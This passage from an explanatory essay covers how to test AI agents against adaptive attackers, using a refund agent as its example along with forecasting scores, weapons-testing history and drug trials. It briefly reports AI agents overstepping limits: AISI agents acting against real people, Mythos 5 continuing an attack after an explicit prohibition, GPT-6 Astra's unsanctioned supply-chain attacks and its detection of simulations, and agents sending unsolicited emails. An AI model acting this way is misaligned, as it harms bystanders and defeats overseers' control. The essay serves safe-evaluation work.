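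The company will want to repair the agent between rounds, as it would in real life. It should also keep an unrepaired copy and let the attackers try both. Their results against the unrepaired copy show how much they have learned, and the difference between the copies shows how much the repair helped. Without the unrepaired copy, more skilled attackers could offset a good repair, and it would look as if nothing had changed.

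### Forecasts that someone can check

Before release, the company should record a numerical forecast, such as a 30% chance that wrongful refunds will exceed 50 in a given month. It can then score the forecast against what happened. A common method is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

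Here *p* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose refunds exceed 50 in two of the first six months. One team tested only honest customers and gave a 5% chance of this every month. It scores 0.0025 for each of the other four months and 0.9025 for each of the two months when refunds exceeded 50, an average of 0.30. A second team tested several rounds of attackers and gave a 30% chance every month. It scores 0.09 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. The first team was nearly right in four months, but its confidence in the other two gave it a worse average than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

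Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes the true chance is *q* and reports *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

Six months of scores is too little to judge a team, particularly since the months aren't independent. A trick that circulates in March will probably still circulate in April. Scores become informative over dozens of products. They also need a baseline for comparison, such as the assumption that nothing will change. OpenAI's replays of conversations failed to beat that baseline for GPT-5.4.

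The forecast's score can be wrong if the company counts only the fraud it catches, so the company should have people audit a random sample of all refunds. The score can also mislead if managers read the forecast and add checks that prevent the fraud it warns about. The forecast should therefore list the safeguards it assumes.

### The Sergeant York gun

Armies faced a similar problem long before AI companies did, because a weapon can meet its specification on a test range and still be of little use in combat. The US military separates *developmental testing*, in which engineers check whether a weapon meets its specification, from *operational testing*, in which ordinary troops use it under conditions meant to resemble combat. In 1983 Congress required the Pentagon to set up an independent office to oversee operational testing.

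An early case was the Sergeant York, or DIVAD, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. GAO, Congress's auditor, testified that a test begun in November 1981 found that faults from the original competition remained. The Army cancelled a later seven-month reliability test because the prototypes weren't fit for it. Production went ahead anyway, with little information about the gun's reliability, according to GAO's review of several weapons programmes. By late 1984 the gun had become a symbol of "rigged tests" and other failings, according to Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984).

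Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered $54 million of tests under battlefield conditions, and the new office monitored them. Time reported that the results were abysmal and that the office's director judged the gun "not operationally effective" in its protective role. Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* adds that the gun had trouble hitting a hovering helicopter. Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion.

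His reason, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985), was that the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and wasn't worth the extra cost. Test designers can use the same comparison with the existing alternative, which a specification doesn't include. The refund agent's owner, for example, should ask how many wrongful refunds its human staff issue, since they get fooled too.

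The case is also a good argument for testing early and keeping the tester independent of the developer. The realistic tests cost 3% of what the Pentagon had already spent, and would have saved far more than that if they had come before production. Independence also matters for reporting, because GAO found that the Pentagon had omitted or misrepresented some operational test results in its reports to Congress.

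The cancellation of one gun doesn't prove that operational testing usually works. GAO later counted 32 cases in which weapons tests failed to reproduce operational conditions adequately, but it drew them from earlier reports of problems, so they don't show how common the fault was. Operational tests are also still staged, with pilots from the gunners' own side playing the enemy.

### What drug trials can lend

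In 1967 the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch drew a similar distinction in medicine between *explanatory* trials, which test whether a treatment works under controlled conditions, and *pragmatic* trials, which are meant to show which treatment doctors should choose. In one of their examples, patients would take a drug for 30 days before radiotherapy to make the radiation more effective. In an explanatory trial, the comparison group would also wait 30 days, so that only the drug differed. In a pragmatic trial, that group would start radiotherapy at once, because a doctor who didn't use the drug would have no reason to wait.

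A pragmatic trial of the refund agent would randomly assign real customers to the agent or to the usual staff, then record all outcomes for both groups, including complaints and repeat contacts. It should assign customers rather than conversations, because otherwise a fraudster whom the staff refused could try again and get the agent.

A trial with a few hundred customers gives fraudsters little reason to study the agent, so the agent may do well in the trial and still fail after full release. Most drug trials don't have this weakness. Antibiotics are the closest medical parallel, because wider use of one encourages the spread of resistant bacteria. The trial would give good evidence about ordinary customers, but the company would still need to hire attackers to estimate how often a trick would work once fraudsters had refined it.

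### The weakest link

Companies rarely have good evidence on every point that matters, and a large amount of one kind can hide the lack of another. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a rule for this. They grade the evidence from a test on 15 dimensions, such as how well the testers could observe the system and how closely the target resembled the real one. Each grade is absent, weak, moderate or strong. A claim about the field then gets the lowest grade among the dimensions it depends on:

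$$\text{grade of claim} = \min_{d\,\in\,\text{needed}} \text{grade}(d)$$

One of their worked examples resembles the refund agent. In it, somebody concludes that agents are safe to use with real accounts because they do well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with imitation websites and tools. The tests are fully recorded and repeatable, so observation and reproducibility can both count as strong. But nothing in the tests shows that permission controls would contain an agent with access to a real account. The grade for containment is therefore absent, and so is the grade for the whole claim. The tests still support the narrower claim that agents can complete those tasks with those imitation tools.

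Under this rule, ten thousand more conversations with honest simulated customers would not strengthen a claim about fraud. The rule also allows for safeguards outside the agent. If the payment software requires a person's approval for any refund above $50, the claim that no automatic refund exceeds $50 no longer depends on the agent's judgement. The company must instead show that the agent can't change the limit. A claim about total losses would need further support, because a customer might collect ten $50 refunds on one order.

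Singh and colleagues say that the resulting grade is not a probability of safety and that strong grades on every dimension don't prove a claim. Choosing which dimensions a claim needs is partly a matter of judgement, so a company could get a better grade by leaving out an awkward one, which Singh and colleagues forbid. The rule also lowers the grade as much for a gap that affects one customer in 10,000 as for one that affects half of them. It is useful for finding what to measure next, but worst-case bounds are better for deciding whether that measurement is worth paying for.

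### What to report

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for reporting long tests on real tasks, based partly on their App Store experiment. They found that almost every published test of this type lacked at least one important practice, such as a clear definition of what it measured or a public record of the agent's actions.

| Recommendation | Reason | In a test of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
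| State what the test measures | Readers otherwise draw different conclusions from the same result | Count wrongful refunds, not "security" |
| Record every human intervention | Help can make an agent look more independent than it is | Note when staff overrule a refund |
| Analyse and release the logs | Outsiders can check the conclusions | Show how each trick worked |
| Monitor the run live | Reading logs afterwards is too late to prevent harm | Stop if the agent contacts a real customer |
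| Rehearse first | Faults in the set-up can spoil the results | Check the imitation payment system |
| Report the cost | Success often rises with the budget | Give attackers' hours and model fees |

Two past projects show why tests need careful design. When Anthropic used agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a result well below professional standards. It wasn't clear whether the experiment was meant to measure speed or quality. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

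Releasing logs is riskier when the test involves fraud, because a full log of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it. The shop could give the logs to an outside auditor immediately and publish them after it has fixed the agent, though competitors' agents may still have the same weakness.

### Realism against containment

The more realistic a test is, the more harm it can do in the real world. After UK AISI's agents acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of the design of its tests and their environments. By 1 October, AISI was able to resume most of its testing.

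Security experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) argued that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the strongest models and that tests may need complete isolation. In October, OpenAI said it would stop giving its frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

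The same month, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises testers to give agents only the access they need, tell them clearly what is out of bounds, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, if possible only to approved addresses. It also advises testers to use each test environment only once where they can, expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in it, be able to stop a run quickly, and check the containment again before resuming.

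*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This advice may be hard to follow. The president of METR told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors during tests, because agents produce more data than people can read.

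*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian guidance from November, warns against relying only on instructions or a model's own safeguards. The replays of AISI's incident support this advice, since Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack after an explicit prohibition.

Each precaution removes something that a real attacker has:

- **Internet access.** An agent without it can't download a new tool, look up a flaw published that morning or use a password that someone has left exposed online. A failure may therefore understate what the same agent could do when connected.
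- **Live monitoring.** If a monitor stops a run, nobody learns how the run would have ended. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks succeed and the monitor stops another 12. The success rate without the monitor lies between 30% and 42%, and counting the 12 as failures would hide this.
- **Clear limits.** These make agents behave better, so the results apply best to customers who give their agents equally clear limits.
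- **Single-use environments.** They prevent agents from leaving notes for each other, but attackers need to learn between rounds. The testers can carry selected notes across themselves and keep a record of what they passed on.

### Substitutes for the live world

The safest substitute for real services is to simulate every service the agent might contact, as in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). But the agent may notice the simulation, as Astra often did. Where accuracy matters more than variety, testers can instead give agents working copies of real services, such as an offline copy of a public software library. These copies respond as the originals would, but someone has to build and update them, and they include only what the testers thought to copy.

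A second substitute is a live target whose owner consents. The refund agent's company can hire people to make fraudulent requests through the ordinary website and return any money they receive. Only a few managers should know when the attacks will happen, because staff who expect them will be unusually alert or, like the university's IT team, unusually helpful. Everyone whose systems the attack touches has to consent, which may include the shop's payment provider.

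Companies can also release a system in stages. Singh and colleagues describe a supervised field trial as a way to expose a system to real conditions while restricting what it may do. The agent might start with 500 conversations a month and a person approving each refund, then get more freedom as the evidence improves. But the first stage would include only about five hostile conversations. If each has a 20% chance of success, there is a 33% chance that none succeeds, so a month without successful fraud is weak evidence that the agent can resist it. Fraudsters may also not target the agent until later. The company should therefore make the limits easy to restore and decide in advance what would trigger that, such as 40 wrongful refunds in a month.

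The simulated services are best for seeing what an agent would do without limits, while the consenting target is better for measuring whether staff respond. Neither shows how many customers turn hostile, which testers can learn only after release.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Tests with learning opponents are expensive. Ghanem says realistic ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems, which he thinks is probably good. People have long argued about cost in weapons testing, too. In *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, POGO complains that industry wrote much of the proposed language that would have made the Pentagon's testing office consider cost and delay before asking for more realism. POGO is an advocacy group that favours strict testing, but the worry about who sets the budget is reasonable.

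For a small shop, the objection may be right. Suppose a full set of adaptive tests costs $40,000 and would prevent a two-month outbreak of 600 wrongful refunds a month, worth $60,000 in total. The tests pay for themselves only if the chance of an outbreak is above 67%, and requiring a person to approve refunds would probably be cheaper. But if a supplier sells the same agent to 100 such shops, one trick could work on all of them, and the tests would pay for themselves if the chance of an outbreak were above about 0.7%.

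Poor reproducibility is a more serious scientific problem. Kapoor and colleagues concede that live tests are hard to repeat exactly and can't cleanly rank models, since results may vary more between runs than between agents. Testers can reduce the problem by also running a fixed set of attacks, which allows comparisons over time, and by using several independent groups of attackers. If one group succeeds 5% of the time and another 60%, the shop should focus on the 60% rather than the average, because the better group's trick would spread.

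The remaining objection is that results depend on the defender's skill. This matters little for the refund agent, because the claim concerns one company and the test can use that company's fraud team. It is a problem for an institute that tests a model on behalf of everyone. The institute could report success against several levels of defence, from none to a staffed security team, and use a frozen AI defender for the levels in between. The *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments show that AI defenders are cheap enough for this. A frozen defender would give every attacker the same opposition, but the institute would have to replace it every few months. To keep results comparable after each change, it would also have to run some of the old attackers against the new defender.
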